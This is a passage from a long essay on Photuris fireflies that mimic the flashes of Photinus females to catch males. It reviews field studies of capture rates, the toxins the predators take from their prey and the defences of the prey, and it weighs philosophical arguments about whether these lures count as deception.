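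Copeland objected in a 1983 exchange with Lloyd, which El-Hani and colleagues summarise. Lloyd's case rested on a correlation between the males' patterns and those of the prey, and Copeland thought other mechanisms might explain it. He also pointed to the switch he had helped to discover, in which females answer their own males until they mate and then turn to prey. A male that found a female by imitating prey would find one that had already mated and, on the 1975 evidence, ignored the pattern of her own species, so it was hard to see how the imitation would help him reproduce.

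Lloyd replied that confined fireflies do not show their normal communication, including aggressive mimicry. He thought Copeland had treated his field data unfairly and had not named a specific alternative mechanism. He also suggested why a male might pursue a mated female. She might prefer some males to others and mate again with a better one. The male might give her something of value, or he might inseminate her by force.

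Lloyd's complaint about cages does not refute the switch in females' responses after mating, although his own earlier failures with caged females give it some support. If confinement simply made females unresponsive, virgin and mated females should both have answered less, but Nelson and colleagues found that the two groups answered different patterns.

Copeland was right that the resemblance alone could not establish what the extra patterns are for. A *Photuris* male may change patterns for reasons unrelated to prey, as the *Photuris* "A" males did over rough vegetation. Lloyd's stronger evidence is that a male returns to his own pattern after receiving a lure, which a chance resemblance would not explain. But males might change patterns after any answer from below. One could test this by answering them with a flashlight, sometimes with the female's lure and sometimes at a delay that no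 female uses.

According to El-Hani and colleagues, males of one species seem to have lost their own flash pattern and kept only the copied one. A female of that species could not tell a mate from prey by the pattern alone.

### Whether a hunting female can mate again

Lloyd's explanation requires a mated female to become receptive again. He says in the monograph that the extra patterns must serve to bring hunting females back to mating, but he infers this from what the males do.

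Better evidence has since come from *Photuris lugubris*, a Mexican species that hunts *Photinus palaciosi*. In 2022, Maquitico and colleagues collected 14 females. Twelve were mating when caught, and the other two were courting males and mated with them that night. The researchers then offered each female three to six new males, one a night. Six of the 14 mated again, and one mated six times in all. Females given more opportunities mated more often, so the true proportion that would mate again may be higher.

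This shows that one mating does not end receptivity in *lugubris*. Maquitico and colleagues caught these females early in the season, before or just as hunting began, so the result doesn't establish whether a hunting female can return to mating. In their 2024 paper, they report seeing five males mate with hunting females during the hunting period. One of the females dropped a partly eaten *Photinus* male to mate.

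A female can therefore move from hunting to mating within an evening, at least in *lugubris*. Copeland's objection is much weaker if *versicolor* females can do the same. The observations do less to support Lloyd's hypothesis, because none of them shows that a male found his mate by imitating prey. An experiment could test this by showing a hunting female a prey pattern until she answered, then switching to the pattern of her own males to see whether she became receptive. Other hunting females would see only their own males' pattern. If they became receptive just as readily, imitating prey would help a male locate a female but would not make her willing to mate.

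### What her own males can rely on

Virgin and mated *versicolor* females can respond differently to the same *macdermotti* pattern, so a female's readiness to lure depends largely on her own state. Mating also changes the timing of her answers to her own males. Once she is hunting, the passing male's signal affects when she flashes, and this is true whether she recognises his species or only responds to his rhythm. She therefore does not have to judge each male and choose between honesty and deceit.

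*Lugubris* females may be more flexible. In 2022 Maquitico and colleagues watched one female court a male of her own species while also answering *Photinus* males flying nearby, with what they considered clearly different signals. If further observations confirm this, a female can signal honestly to some males and deceptively to others within the same few minutes.

A female's answers to males of her own species are most reliably honest before she mates, because an unmated female that answers their pattern is normally ready to mate, and her answer leads a male to her. After she mates, it is less clear what her answer means. It misleads nobody if males ignore its new delay, and it is still honest if they come and she mates again. If she eats them instead, she has deceived males of her own species just as she deceives *Photinus*. The answers of virgins vary so much that males may have to accept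 a wide range of delays, which could include those of some mated females. Playing the answers of mated *versicolor* females back to *versicolor* males would show whether the males still approach.

*Firefly Parasites and Predators* (Lloyd 1973) lists *Photuris* males among the females' prey, but these may belong to other species in the genus, so the list does not establish that females lure males of their own species. Males of *lugubris* may still have reason to be careful. In 2023, Yara Maquitico had the impression that they courted hunting females more cautiously, and the exchanges of signals lasted much longer than earlier in the season.

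## 1979 to 2024: what the lure gains, how often it fails and how prey respond

By Searcy and Nowicki's definition, an animal deceives another only if it benefits from the other's response. A *Photuris* female that catches a *Photinus* male gets food. Thomas Eisner and his colleagues at Cornell University found in the 1990s that she also gets a poison, and later experiments suggest the poison may matter more to her than the food.

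### A poison taken from prey

Many predators find fireflies distasteful. Eisner, Wiemer and colleagues (1978), in *Lucibufagins*, used feeding tests with thrushes to isolate three steroids from *Photinus ignitus* and *Photinus marginellus*. These steroids at least partly explain the birds' dislike. The chemists named them lucibufagins, from the Latin for light and toad, because some toads carry similar toxins. Lucibufagins block the sodium-potassium pump, an enzyme that animal cells use to push sodium out and draw potassium in. They act much like the heart drug digoxin but are more toxic, according to Smedley, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *The Source of Firefly Chemical Defenses*.

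*Firefly "femmes fatales" acquire defensive steroids (lucibufagins) from their firefly prey* (Eisner, Goetz and colleagues, 1997) traced the lucibufagins in *Photuris* females to the *Photinus* males they eat. In the laboratory, six females ate two *Photinus ignitus* males each. The team also offered *Photuris* females to *Phidippus* jumping spiders. According to Discover's *Femmes Fatales Fireflies*, the spiders ate females that had not fed on fireflies and dropped those that had.

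A female *Photuris* gets almost all of her poisons, called lucibufagins, from what she eats, although Silent Sparks' *Notes 7*, a page on the biologist Sara Lewis's website, mentions traces in some laboratory-reared *Photuris* that had never had *Photinus* prey. Other fireflies can make their own. Smedley and colleagues fed larvae of *Pyractomena borealis* cholesterol labelled with a heavy form of carbon, and the label turned up in the larvae's lucibufagins. They also noted that lucibufagins from *Photuris* carry an oxygen group in the position typical of *Photinus*, so the females that chemists have studied probably ate mostly *Photinus*. Female *Photuris* alter the lucibufagins they eat. In *Metabolic transformations of acquired lucibufagins by firefly "femmes fatales"*, González, Schroeder and colleagues found that predator and prey contain different mixtures.

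*Photuris* also has to survive the poison it stores. Yang, Borne and colleagues (2023), in *Predatory fireflies and their toxic firefly prey have evolved distinct toxic resistance strategies*, found that predator and prey both have sodium-potassium pumps that resist the toxin. The prey species have a single copy of the gene for the part of the pump that the toxin binds to. In the *Photuris* lineage that gene duplicated several times, and some of the extra copies make a more resistant pump. Both groups share the earliest changes to the gene, so the ancestors of *Photuris* probably had some resistance before they specialised in eating fireflies.

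*Photuris* females have become very specialised in what they eat. *The Dark Side of the Light Show* (Lewis, Faust and De Cock, 2012) reports that 11 captive females all ate fireflies, but none ate the beetle larvae, flies, click beetles, grasshoppers or bugs they were offered. This suggests that they eat fireflies for more than calories.

### Two meals and no extra eggs

Measuring what the prey is worth requires knowing everything a female has eaten. For *Chemical egg defense in Photuris firefly "femmes fatales"* (1999), González, Hare and Eisner reared females from larvae collected near Ithaca, New York, and mated them in the laboratory. They then offered 53 females two *Photinus ignitus* males each and gave 49 others only water. All but one of the 53 ate both males.

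The food made no measurable difference to how long the females lived or how much they reproduced. Fed females lived 16 days on average and unfed females 17, and the two groups weighed about the same at death. Among females that laid eggs, fed ones averaged 26 eggs and unfed ones 33, a difference that could be due to chance.

Fed females passed some of their lucibufagin on to their eggs, while the eggs of unfed females contained almost none. All the eggs also contained a second defensive compound, a betaine, which *Photuris* probably makes itself. Ladybird larvae and ants mostly refused the eggs whether or not they contained lucibufagin, but earwigs ate some. González and colleagues then put each compound on moth eggs that all three predators normally eat. Lucibufagin deterred all three, but the betaine deterred only the ladybird larvae and the ants. Lucibufagin from prey is therefore probably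 most useful against egg-eaters that tolerate the betaine. In a field test, both compounds reduced the number of moth eggs that disappeared.

Two males may be too little food to show an effect on egg number. One of the captive females that Lewis and colleagues tested ate eight of the 11 fireflies they offered her over a week. A captive female also does not need to fly or spend an evening signalling, so she may need less food than a wild one. Even so, the experiment shows that part of the benefit of deceiving a male can come well afterwards, such as when a spider drops the female a few days later or an earwig leaves her eggs alone.

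### The risk to a searching male

In a count published in 1979, Lloyd followed 199 males of the prey genus, *Photinus*, as they flew and flashed. Two females of their own species and 11 *Photuris* females answered them.

The answers could be this lopsided even if predators did not outnumber mates. A *Photinus* female has no more reason to answer that evening once she has mated, but a hunting *Photuris* female that misses one male can answer the next, and Lloyd's female by the stream answered twelve. At least 186 of the 199 males got no answer from either a mate or a predator while Lloyd was following them.

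The count of 11 answers does not show how many males died. That depends on how often a *Photuris* female catches a male she has answered, and the published capture rates differ by more than a factor of ten.

### What the capture rates count

The main figures from the field come from different species, and the observers did not all count the same thing.

| Predator and prey | What the observer counted | Captures |
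|---|---|---|
| Unidentified black *Photuris* and a *Photinus* species, 1965 | Males that one female answered in half an hour | 1 of 12 |
| *Photuris versicolor* and four prey species | Rate of capture for each prey species | 4%, 9%, 20% and 54% |
| *Photuris carrorum* and *Photinus macdermotti* | Males that one female answered, up to and including the one she caught | 1 of 26 |
| *Photuris lugubris* and *Photinus palaciosi*, 2023 | Observations of a hunting female | 9 of 92 |

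The first three rows are Lloyd's work. Both single-female counts come from hunts that ended in a capture, and an observer is more likely to write up such a hunt than an evening when nothing happened. The four *versicolor* percentages are for two species of *Photinus* and two of *Photuris*. Maquitico and colleagues cite them in their 2024 paper without giving the number of hunts behind each, and point out that Lloyd did not explain why the rates differed so much. The lure may suit some prey better than others, or some males may be easier to hold once they arrive. The 54 per cent figure shows that the lure can succeed more often than it fails.

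The Mexican figure is the best documented. Between 30 June and 22 July 2023, Maquitico and colleagues walked forest paths in central Mexico at night until they found a *lugubris* female. One observer then watched her from a metre or less until she flew away or stopped responding to males. The team spent about 57 hours watching females and another 153 looking for them. In 83 of the 92 observations, the female exchanged signals with at least one male, and in nine she caught one.

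The 9.8 per cent is the share of observations that ended in a meal. A female that answered ten males and caught one would count as a complete success, even though she caught only 10 per cent of the males. Many of the Mexican females attracted several males, so the chance that any one of those males died was almost certainly below 9.8 per cent. The figure is therefore not comparable with Lloyd's 9 per cent for one of the *versicolor* prey species, although the two numbers are close.

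Maquitico and colleagues did not mark the females, because the population was small and the insects stop signalling when touched, so some females probably appear in the data more than once. The nine captures exclude four cases in which the team found a female already eating a male. Including them would give 13 captures in 96 observations, about 14 per cent, but would mix hunts the observers watched with hunts they missed.

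A reviewer of the paper gave two reasons why the estimate might be too low. First, most captures happened early in the evening, and a female that is busy eating may be harder to find later. Maquitico and colleagues thought this was a minor problem because feeding females still glow. Second, if some females hunt better than others, the good hunters will have finished early, and observers who arrive late will mostly find the poor ones. The team accepted this point because a few people could not cover the whole forest at the start of the night.

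All nine captures came on the female's first attack of the night, although some females attacked as many as six times. Maquitico and colleagues suggest that females may differ in skill. They may be right, but part of the pattern arises because eating a male takes several hours. A female that succeeds at once has little time for a second attempt, so the females that attack several times are those that failed at first. Separating skill from luck would require following marked females over many nights.

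Egg chemistry gives a longer record of wild females' success. González and colleagues also analysed eggs from 13 *Photuris* females that they had caught during the *ignitus* season. Five clusters contained no more lucibufagin than expected from an unfed female, five contained about as much as expected after a single male, and three matched the eggs of females that had eaten two. If those comparisons are sound, eight of the 13 females had eaten at least one firefly before capture. A female can fail on most nights and still feed before she lays her eggs. However, lucibufagin in an egg does not show how the mother caught her prey, so this measures the success of hunting in general and not of the lure.

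How to interpret the count of 199 males depends heavily on the capture rate. If *Photuris* females caught 4 per cent of the males they answered, their 11 answers would probably have led to no deaths. At 54 per cent, they would have led to about six deaths, three times the number of answers the males got from possible mates. These rates come from other species and perhaps other ways of counting, so they only show how uncertain the number of deaths is.

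### Luring without copying

A female may attract prey without imitating anything. Maquitico and colleagues concluded in 2022 that *lugubris* females lure *Photinus palaciosi* males, but declined to call this aggressive mimicry because they had not compared the females' answers with those of *Photinus* females. The males might have been coming to an ordinary *lugubris* courtship glow.

They did have some suggestive evidence. In their first season, before they knew that a *Photuris* species lived in the forest, they mistook *Photuris* females for *Photinus* females at least 11 times. But a person looking for a glow in the undergrowth may be easier to fool than a male *Photinus*, or may rely on different features.

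*lugubris* females answer prey with different glows from those they give their own males, so the prey are probably not responding only to the predator's courtship signal. The females also press their lanterns against the leaf. This may hide their size, since they are much larger than *Photinus* females, or it may make their answer look more like the prey female's. Measuring the prey female's answer and the predator's answers to prey and to her own males would settle whether the lure is a copy.

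More males came within 5 centimetres of a female when she had more signal exchanges and, to a lesser extent, when more males were flying within 3 metres of her. Maquitico and colleagues take the correlation with exchanges as a measure of the lure's effect, but a female surrounded by males has more chances both to signal and to be approached, which weakens this evidence. Some males also came without any exchange, apparently because other males were flashing near her.

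### How males get away

*Lugubris* females readily attack males within reach, so unwillingness does not explain their failures. Maquitico and colleagues shut 16 females in containers of about a litre, each with a *palaciosi* male. Fifteen attacked, and 13 had eaten the male by morning. Some males broke free at first but could not leave the container. In the forest, a male can escape before the female gets near him.

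Some males never come close enough for her to attack. They hover within a metre of her and trade signals for several minutes, or up to 40 minutes in the longest interaction the team saw. Others land on plants up to half a metre away and approach slowly on foot or in short jumps. When courting females of their own species, *palaciosi* males fly in more directly and walk faster after landing. Maquitico and colleagues call the males near predators "hesitant" or "cautious", but they base the comparison on their general experience of the species and did not time the two approaches.

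If the female moves toward a male, he often drops several centimetres, and she does not follow. He may be responding to her movement or to the leaf shaking. She usually turns off her lantern before she attacks, so he can no longer locate her by its light.

Other prey have a defence that works after the female has bitten them. Lewis and colleagues put males of several firefly species in containers with *Photuris* females for 24 hours. The females ate between 60 and 76 per cent of the males of *Photinus carolinus*, *macdermotti* and *marginellus*, but only 12.5 per cent of the 40 *Photinus pyralis* males. Many of the surviving *pyralis* males had bite marks and dried blood. When a female bites, a *pyralis* male releases a thick white fluid that quickly sets and can gum up her mouthparts. Most females in the containers came back later to finish the meal, but outdoors the male would probably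 have gone by then.

This fluid cannot be the whole explanation, because *carolinus* males also released a lot of it and the females ate most of them. Lewis and colleagues suggest that *pyralis* may contain another deterrent, or less desirable forms of lucibufagin. They used 11 females from at least three *Photuris* species, so differences between the predators may also have affected the results.

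None of these trials tested the lure, since predator and prey were already in the same container. A species that is easily eaten in a container may be very hard to attract in a meadow, and the reverse is also possible. Lloyd's Illinois female of 1963 answered the *pyralis* pattern at the right delay, yet *pyralis* males are among the hardest prey to finish eating. The females also readily ate day-active fireflies, which, according to Silent Sparks' *What's for Dinner Tonight?* (2017), they would not usually meet. Their readiness to eat a species is therefore not evidence that they have evolved a way to lure it.

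### Hunting without a false signal

Females of some *Photuris* species also catch fireflies in the air, following a male's flashes and seizing him. Others steal fireflies that spiders have caught and wrapped, as Barber's early sightings had suggested. *Silent Sparks* lists both methods alongside the lure. The thieves can usually take the prey from the spider, but other *Photuris* at the web occasionally eat the thieves.

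Neither method needs a false signal. A female that attacks in the air is eavesdropping on a signal the male meant for someone else, and she may not have shown a light for him to misread. So a *Photinus* male that ignored every answer would still not be entirely safe from *Photuris* unless he also stopped flashing.

Females at the Mexican site seem to hunt mainly by luring. In three seasons, Maquitico and colleagues never saw a *lugubris* female chase a male in flight or take one from a web, although *Photinus* males often hung in webs there with their lanterns lit. Two local guides each described one possible aerial attack. The team did not watch webs or perched males systematically, so it could not rule out these other methods. If females do use them, the 9.8 per cent rate underestimates how often they eat.

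### Which defences Photuris caused

In his 2018 monograph, Lloyd called the hunting females "the Jaws of firefly signal ecology" and wrote that their influence on flashing species must be expected to be significant. He based this prediction on the danger the females pose. Confirming it requires showing that a defence exists, that it saves males from *Photuris*, and that it spread because of that protection.

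For *palaciosi*, the observations support the first step and part of the second. Males hesitate and drop, and most of them survive. Maquitico and colleagues consider this consistent with an evolutionary race between predator and prey. They invoke the life-dinner principle, which holds that selection should act more strongly on the prey because a failed hunt only deprives the predator of a meal, while a failed escape kills the prey. The comparison is less simple here because a female that misses a *Photinus* male also loses the poison that would protect her and her eggs. Selection on the prey is also weak if males rarely meet a predator, however deadly it is. In 2022 the same group judged that *lugubris* probably kills few *palaciosi* males, given how many males there are and how often the females fail.

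The males' behavior also has simpler explanations. A male may hesitate because the answer is a poor copy and he is not sure what he is looking at. Dropping would save him from a spider as well as a firefly. The sticky blood of *pyralis*, which looks well suited to stopping a *Photuris* female, also deters ants.

*Palaciosi* is a good species for testing this. As of 2022, the Mexican forest was the only place where *Photuris* was known to hunt it, and Maquitico and colleagues had previously studied it in places with no *Photuris*, including sites in the state of Tlaxcala. If males from those places hesitate and drop just as readily when they see a *lugubris* female's glow, predation by *lugubris* is unlikely to be the cause. If they fly straight to her, the case for an evolved defence becomes much stronger, although researchers would still have to rule out that males at the hunting site learn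 caution from earlier escapes.

Another possible defence is to avoid the predator. *Photuris* hunts on summer nights, whereas the winter firefly mates by day and earlier in the year. It has no light organ as an adult and apparently finds mates by scent. *Escape into Winter* explores the idea that its unusual season is an escape from *Photuris*, and includes experiments that put the two species together. Such experiments can show that *Photuris* would eat the winter firefly if they met, but not why the winter firefly's ancestors changed season. Food, climate or other predators could also explain the change.

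The broadest evidence comes from a comparison of 34 *Photinus* species. In *Flash Signal Evolution in Photinus Fireflies*, Kathrin Stanger-Hall and Lloyd (2015) linked the intervals in the species' flash signals to the number of *Photuris* species living in the same places. We would expect some link like this if predators had influenced the signals, because a male's timing affects how easily a hunting female can follow him and, if she entrains to his rhythm, when she answers.

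But places with many *Photuris* species may also have many *Photinus* species, which can by itself make *Photinus* signals diverge. Where several species court in the same meadow, selection favours males and females whose signals do not attract other species. Biologists call this character displacement, and Stanger-Hall and Lloyd considered it alongside predation. A count of *Photuris* species is also only a rough measure of danger, since one common species that hunts well could kill more males than four rare ones. An experimenter could test how the intervals affect survival by flying artificial lights with different timings past hunting females and recording which lights the females answer or attack.

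## 2009 to 2020: does the lure still mislead once males expect it?

If selection has made *Photinus* males cautious, their behaviour already allows for the chance that a *Photuris* female is answering, so it is less clear that her flash misleads them. A male whose caution matches the real danger may be taking a reasonable risk when he flies to a lure, even if he is caught, whereas a naive male is making a mistake. Between 2009 and 2020, philosophers debated whether such flashes mislead, mostly disagreeing over whether a signal misleads by being false or by making its receiver's expectations less accurate.

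### A false sign

El-Hani and colleagues argued in 2009 that the *Photuris* female's flash is false. They used the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's theory of signs, in which a sign connects an object with an effect on whoever interprets it. When a *Photinus* female answers a male, the sign is her flash, the object is a receptive female at that spot, and the effect is that he approaches. A *Photuris* female's answer gives him much the same sign and has much the same effect, but the object is a predator.

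In Peirce's theory, only a sign that both picks something out and describes it can be true or false. A portrait with a name under it does this, because the name picks out a person and the picture describes her. El-Hani and colleagues argue that an answering flash has the same two parts in a primitive form. Its position picks out a place, and its pattern describes what is there. A lure picks out the correct place but misdescribes what is there.

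They add that a lure works only if the flash is already habitually linked to a receptive female, so that approaching is normally the right response. It is unclear what "normally" means here, because in Lloyd's count of 199 males, 11 of the 13 answers came from *Photuris*. If that was typical of the site, most answers there did not come from a mate, and a male adapted to the site should expect that.

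### Skyrms's definition

In his book *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms analyzed deception in terms of probabilities, using the sender-receiver game that David Lewis had introduced in 1969. Godfrey-Smith (2012) describes the basic version in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*. One agent sees the world and can only make signs, which are all that the second agent sees before acting. Each act has consequences for both agents that depend on the state of the world.

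The sender's strategy is a rule for which signal to send in each state, and the receiver's is a rule for how to act on each signal. Neither has to understand its rule. Skyrms usually assumes that a signal becomes more common in a state if it brings the sender more than the average payoff in that state, and less common if it brings less. The game is at equilibrium when neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

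Skyrms held that a signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. It deceives if it does this systematically, to the sender's benefit and the receiver's harm. He measured benefit and harm against what each side would have got if the receiver had known the true state. A *Photinus* male who knew that a *Photuris* female was answering would stay away, so she would go hungry and he would be safe. Skyrms thought the lure plainly qualified as deception.

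The probabilities, or a male's "expectations", can be how readily he approaches an answering flash rather than beliefs. Selection can adjust this readiness over generations as predators become more or less common.

### Two males and one flash

Zack Davis's 2020 essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* shows how much the lure's effect depends on what males expect. His example uses two invented firefly species, but it fits *Photinus* and *Photuris*. A male enters a new area that contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. Then he sees the answering flash of his own species.

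| What the area contains | Before the flash | After it, for a naive male | After it, for a male who expects mimics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Predator | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The naive male comes from a population in which only mates have ever given this flash, so he treats it as proof of a mate. The other male comes from a population that has adapted to predators that also give it. For him, the flash rules out an empty area but doesn't help him tell a mate from a predator. A mate is still twice as probable as a predator, but the two probabilities must now add up to 1, so they become 2/3 and 1/3.

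If a predator gave the flash, the naive male's probability for the true state has fallen from 1/6 to 0, which is a change for the worse. The other male's has doubled, from 1/6 to 1/3, so he has learned something true about the area from the predator's flash.

### Why Fallis and Lewis denied the deception

In 2017, Fallis and Lewis's *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* agreed with Skyrms that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits its sender, but they thought his test for misleading signals was too broad.

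By Skyrms's test, the lure misleads even a male who expects mimics, because it raises the probability of a mate from 1/3 to 2/3 when there is no mate. Fallis and Lewis reply with a shell game. A performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets you look under one. It is empty, so the other two cups each go from a 1/3 to a 1/2 chance of hiding the ball. One of those cups is also empty, so the probability of something false has risen. But you have only learned where the ball is not, and it would be strange to say that this misled you.

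Under Skyrms's test, a change in probabilities and its exact reversal can both count as misleading. Suppose the ball is under the first cup. A clue that moves the probabilities from 1/3 each to 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5 raises the probability of the second cup, which is empty. Another clue that moves them back raises the probability of the third cup, which is also empty.

Fallis and Lewis therefore count a signal as misleading only if it makes the probabilities less accurate overall. At equilibrium the lure, like the empty cup, eliminates one false possibility for the male and leaves the ratio between the others unchanged. They concluded that the flash must have misled males when the mimicry began but no longer does. In their view the *Photuris* female is still sneaky but not deceptive.

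They also argued that Skyrms measures the sender's benefit badly. In one of their games, a misleading signal gives the sender a payoff of 4, compared with 0 if the receiver knew the truth, so it passes Skyrms's test. But another available signal would give 12, and the average payoff in that state is 4.5, so selection would make the misleading signal rarer. This objection doesn't affect the firefly, because a *Photuris* female that stays dark attracts no males, so selection can favour luring over silence.

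Their denial has a strange consequence for *Photinus palaciosi*, which *Photuris lugubris* is known to hunt in only one forest. Suppose *P. palaciosi* males there have fully adapted to the predator and males elsewhere have not. The same glow from the same *P. lugubris* female would then deceive a visiting male but not a local one, even if both flew to her and she ate both.

The denial also applies only at equilibrium, and as Skyrms put it, "a lot of life is lived out of equilibrium". The hesitation of forest males does not show that they have reached equilibrium.

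How to measure accuracy is also a problem. Fallis and Lewis write that their argument does not depend on the choice of measure, because all the proposed measures agree about cases like the shell game. But in the shell game the ball is initially equally likely to be under any of the three cups, and the possibilities in a meadow need not be equally likely. Suppose that before a flash the probabilities are 30 per cent for a mate, 3 per cent for a predator and 67 per cent for nothing. After a flash, a male who expects mimics should put the probability of a mate at about 91 per cent and that of a predator at about 9 per cent.

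If a predator gave the flash, the probability the male assigns to the truth has tripled, which is an improvement by any measure based only on that number. The Brier rule, a common alternative, adds up the squared differences between each probability and the truth, so a higher score is worse. By this rule his score goes from 1.48 to 1.65, because he is now nearly certain of a mate who isn't there. Fallis and Lewis have argued in another paper that the Brier rule is a poor measure. They may be right, but when predators are rare enough, their verdict on the lure depends on that argument.

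Fallis and Lewis later changed their minds about the firefly. In *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), they call mimicry a prototypical example of animal deception and propose a new account of what signals mean, under which the mimic does mislead the receiver. Their earlier argument is still worth answering because it follows from a plausible idea about information.

### The mate who isn't there

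A reader commenting on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* replies that the flash makes both a predator and a mate more probable, and that the male approaches because of the possible mate. If the female only needed to inform him that a predator might be near, almost any other flash would do it better, but she uses the one that brings him closer.

The reader gives an example in which an object is to the north, east, south or west of someone searching for it. Two-thirds of witnesses want to help, and one-third want to send the searcher the wrong way. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says it is in the south. A searcher who knows these proportions raises the probability of north from 1/4 to 1/3, since the witness may be hostile. But the probability of south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, so the searcher walks south. It is hard to deny that the witness has deceived the searcher, although the searcher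 now thinks the true answer is more probable than before.

This case differs somewhat from the firefly's, because the witness makes south twice as probable as north when they had been equally probable, whereas the lure leaves the ratio of mates to predators unchanged. But a male has to decide whether flying to a light is worthwhile, not choose between a mate and a predator, and his decision depends first on whether a mate is there at all.

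If we divide Davis's possibilities into just "mate" and "no mate", the flash raises the probability of "mate" from 1/3 to 2/3 and lowers that of "no mate" from 2/3 to 1/3. When a predator is answering, "no mate" is true, so the male is worse informed than before. Fallis and Lewis themselves say that every measure of accuracy gives this result when there are only two possibilities. So whether the same flash misleads him depends on whether we treat an empty spot and a predator as one state or two.

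There is good reason to separate empty spots from predators, since an empty spot wastes a little of the male's time and a predator may kill him, but neither division is simply the right one. It is better to look at how the flash changes his estimate of the value of approaching. Say that a mating is worth 1 to him, flying to a predator is worth minus 1 on average, and flying to an empty spot is worth 0. His estimate is then 1/3 minus 1/6, or 1/6, before the flash and 2/3 minus 1/3, or 1/3, after it. If a predator is there, approaching is really worth minus 1, so the flash has moved his estimate further from the truth.

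If he instead lost 3 by flying to a predator, his estimate would fall from minus 1/6 to minus 1/3, which is closer to the truth, and he would stay away. So in this model a lure misleads a male about the payoff exactly when it gives him reason to approach. This seems a strong answer to Fallis and Lewis's original argument, because the lure can make the male's estimate of the payoff less accurate even if he has adapted perfectly to the presence of predators.

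### What the flash means

Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, reply instead by separating the information a signal carries from what it means. On their account, a flash can have a false meaning even if the male's probabilities are perfectly accurate.

Their version of the firefly game has four states. The female may be a receptive *Photinus*, an unreceptive *Photinus*, a hunting *Photuris* or a *Photuris* that isn't hunting. A receptive *Photinus* or a hunting *Photuris* gives the *Photinus* mating flash, and the others stay dark. The male approaches if he sees the flash. The flash carries the information that one of those two kinds of female is present. If that were also its meaning, the flash could never be false.

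Skyrms and Barrett avoid this by asking how the flash works when sender and receiver have a common interest. A receptive *Photinus* female and a *Photinus* male both gain if he finds her. Among *Photinus* females, only receptive ones give the flash, so it means roughly "I am a receptive *Photinus* female". A *Photuris* female that gives it is sending a signal with a false meaning.

This works even if most of the flashes in a meadow are lures. Skyrms and Barrett remark that sellers of fake handbags may account for most uses of the name "Louis Vuitton", but that the name doesn't get its meaning from them. They think dictionary writers follow this rule without stating it, and that biologists do the same when they call the flash a mating signal. Artiga and Paternotte define deception differently in *Deception as Mimicry* (2023), but they also reject reading the flash as "I am either a sexual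 partner or a predator".

The account requires that honest senders use the signal too. They clearly do when a *Photuris* female answers a *macdermotti* male as his own females would. This is less clear for the rapid flicker that attracted *Photuris congener* males, since Lloyd did not know how their own females answered. And if Vencl and colleagues were right about entrainment, the predator's delay may not closely match that of any prey species. The most natural way to extend the account is to count a flash as part of a male's code if he responds to it as he would to the flash of a female of his own species, in which case a sloppy copy would have the same false meaning as a good one.

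Skyrms and Barrett allow that there may be no single correct account of meaning. Their account explains why the lure is false, but we still need the argument about payoffs to show that the male ends up with worse expectations.

### Judging the whole code

Also in 2019, Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, objected to judging signals one at a time. He argued that the sender and receiver care about how the whole code connects states with acts, and that a signal that looks deceptive on its own may belong to a code that serves both well.

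He used the game Skyrms had used to illustrate deception. Its three states are equally probable, and each cell lists the sender's payoff first and the receiver's second.

| State | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

The sender does best if the receiver chooses act 3 in states 1 and 2, so it sends the same signal in both. The receiver then chooses act 3, which pays 8 for certain, over a gamble worth 5 on average. Skyrms called the shared signal deceptive because it raises the probability of a false state and the receiver would have got 10 if it had known the true state.

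Martínez replied that this code is a reasonable compromise, since the receiver loses little and no other code would raise its payoff without lowering the sender's. He then described a code halfway between the sender's best and the receiver's best, which gives the sender about 7.3 on average and the receiver about 9.3. Even this code contains a signal that points to state 1 with a probability of 0.7, and the sender sometimes sends it in state 2. That signal is deceptive by Skyrms's definition and misleading by the test of Fallis and Lewis, although two parties who wanted to be fair to each other might have designed the code together.

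Birch (2019), in *Altruistic deception*, also argues that a signal can be ambiguous and useful without being deceptive. He counts a signal as deceptive only if the sender strategically exploits the receiver.

No signalling code could benefit both a hunting *Photuris* female and a *Photinus* male. She gains from his approach only by catching him, and he gains nothing from approaching her. If hunting *Photuris* females were the only ones that answered him, his best strategy would be to ignore every flash. The code looks cooperative only if we treat all the females that answer him as one sender. That combined sender shares some of his interests, and he may benefit from the code overall, but the sender's benefits are split between *Photinus* females, which get a mate, and *Photuris* females, which get a meal.

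Martínez is right that no flash means anything outside a code, but the fireflies show that one also has to keep track of who is using the code. In Davis's later essay, *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, a commenter describes deceivers as parasites on a network of honest senders. Receivers who can't distinguish the two must accept being misled, trust everyone less, or spend effort telling them apart. A *Photinus* male is in much the same position.

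### When it pays to approach

We can estimate whether a male should still respond when most answers come from predators. Let *V* be the value to him of a mating and *D* what he loses by dying, both measured in offspring. Take Lloyd's count as the odds, so that 2 of every 13 answers come from mates and 11 from predators. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of the males who respond to a lure die. Approaching an answering flash then pays if

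2/13 × *V* > 11/13 × 0.10 × *D*,

which means that *V* must be more than 0.55 *D*. So approaching can pay even though about 85 per cent of the answers are lures, provided that a mating is worth a little more than half of what the male would lose by dying.

The calculation assumes that the male can't tell the answers apart, that every approach to a real female ends in mating, and that the only drawback of approaching is the risk from *Photuris*. It also combines a count from one *Photinus* species with an invented death rate, and the result is very sensitive to that rate.

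| Share of lures that kill | Value a mating must exceed |
|---|---|
| 4% | 0.22 *D* |
| 10% | 0.55 *D* |
| 18% | about 1 *D* |
| 54% | about 3 *D* |

The odds are also uncertain because they are based on only two answers from *Photinus* females. With four answers, the figure of 0.55 would halve. If rival males prevented half of the approaches to real females from ending in mating, the figure would double.

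A male that dies loses mainly the matings he would have had later. At the 10 per cent death rate, he should approach if he can expect fewer than about 1.8 further matings. El-Hani and colleagues report that on Lloyd's figures a male needs more than seven nights on average to find a mate, so he would have to survive and search for almost two more weeks to expect 1.8 matings. A male with less time left than that has good reason to approach.

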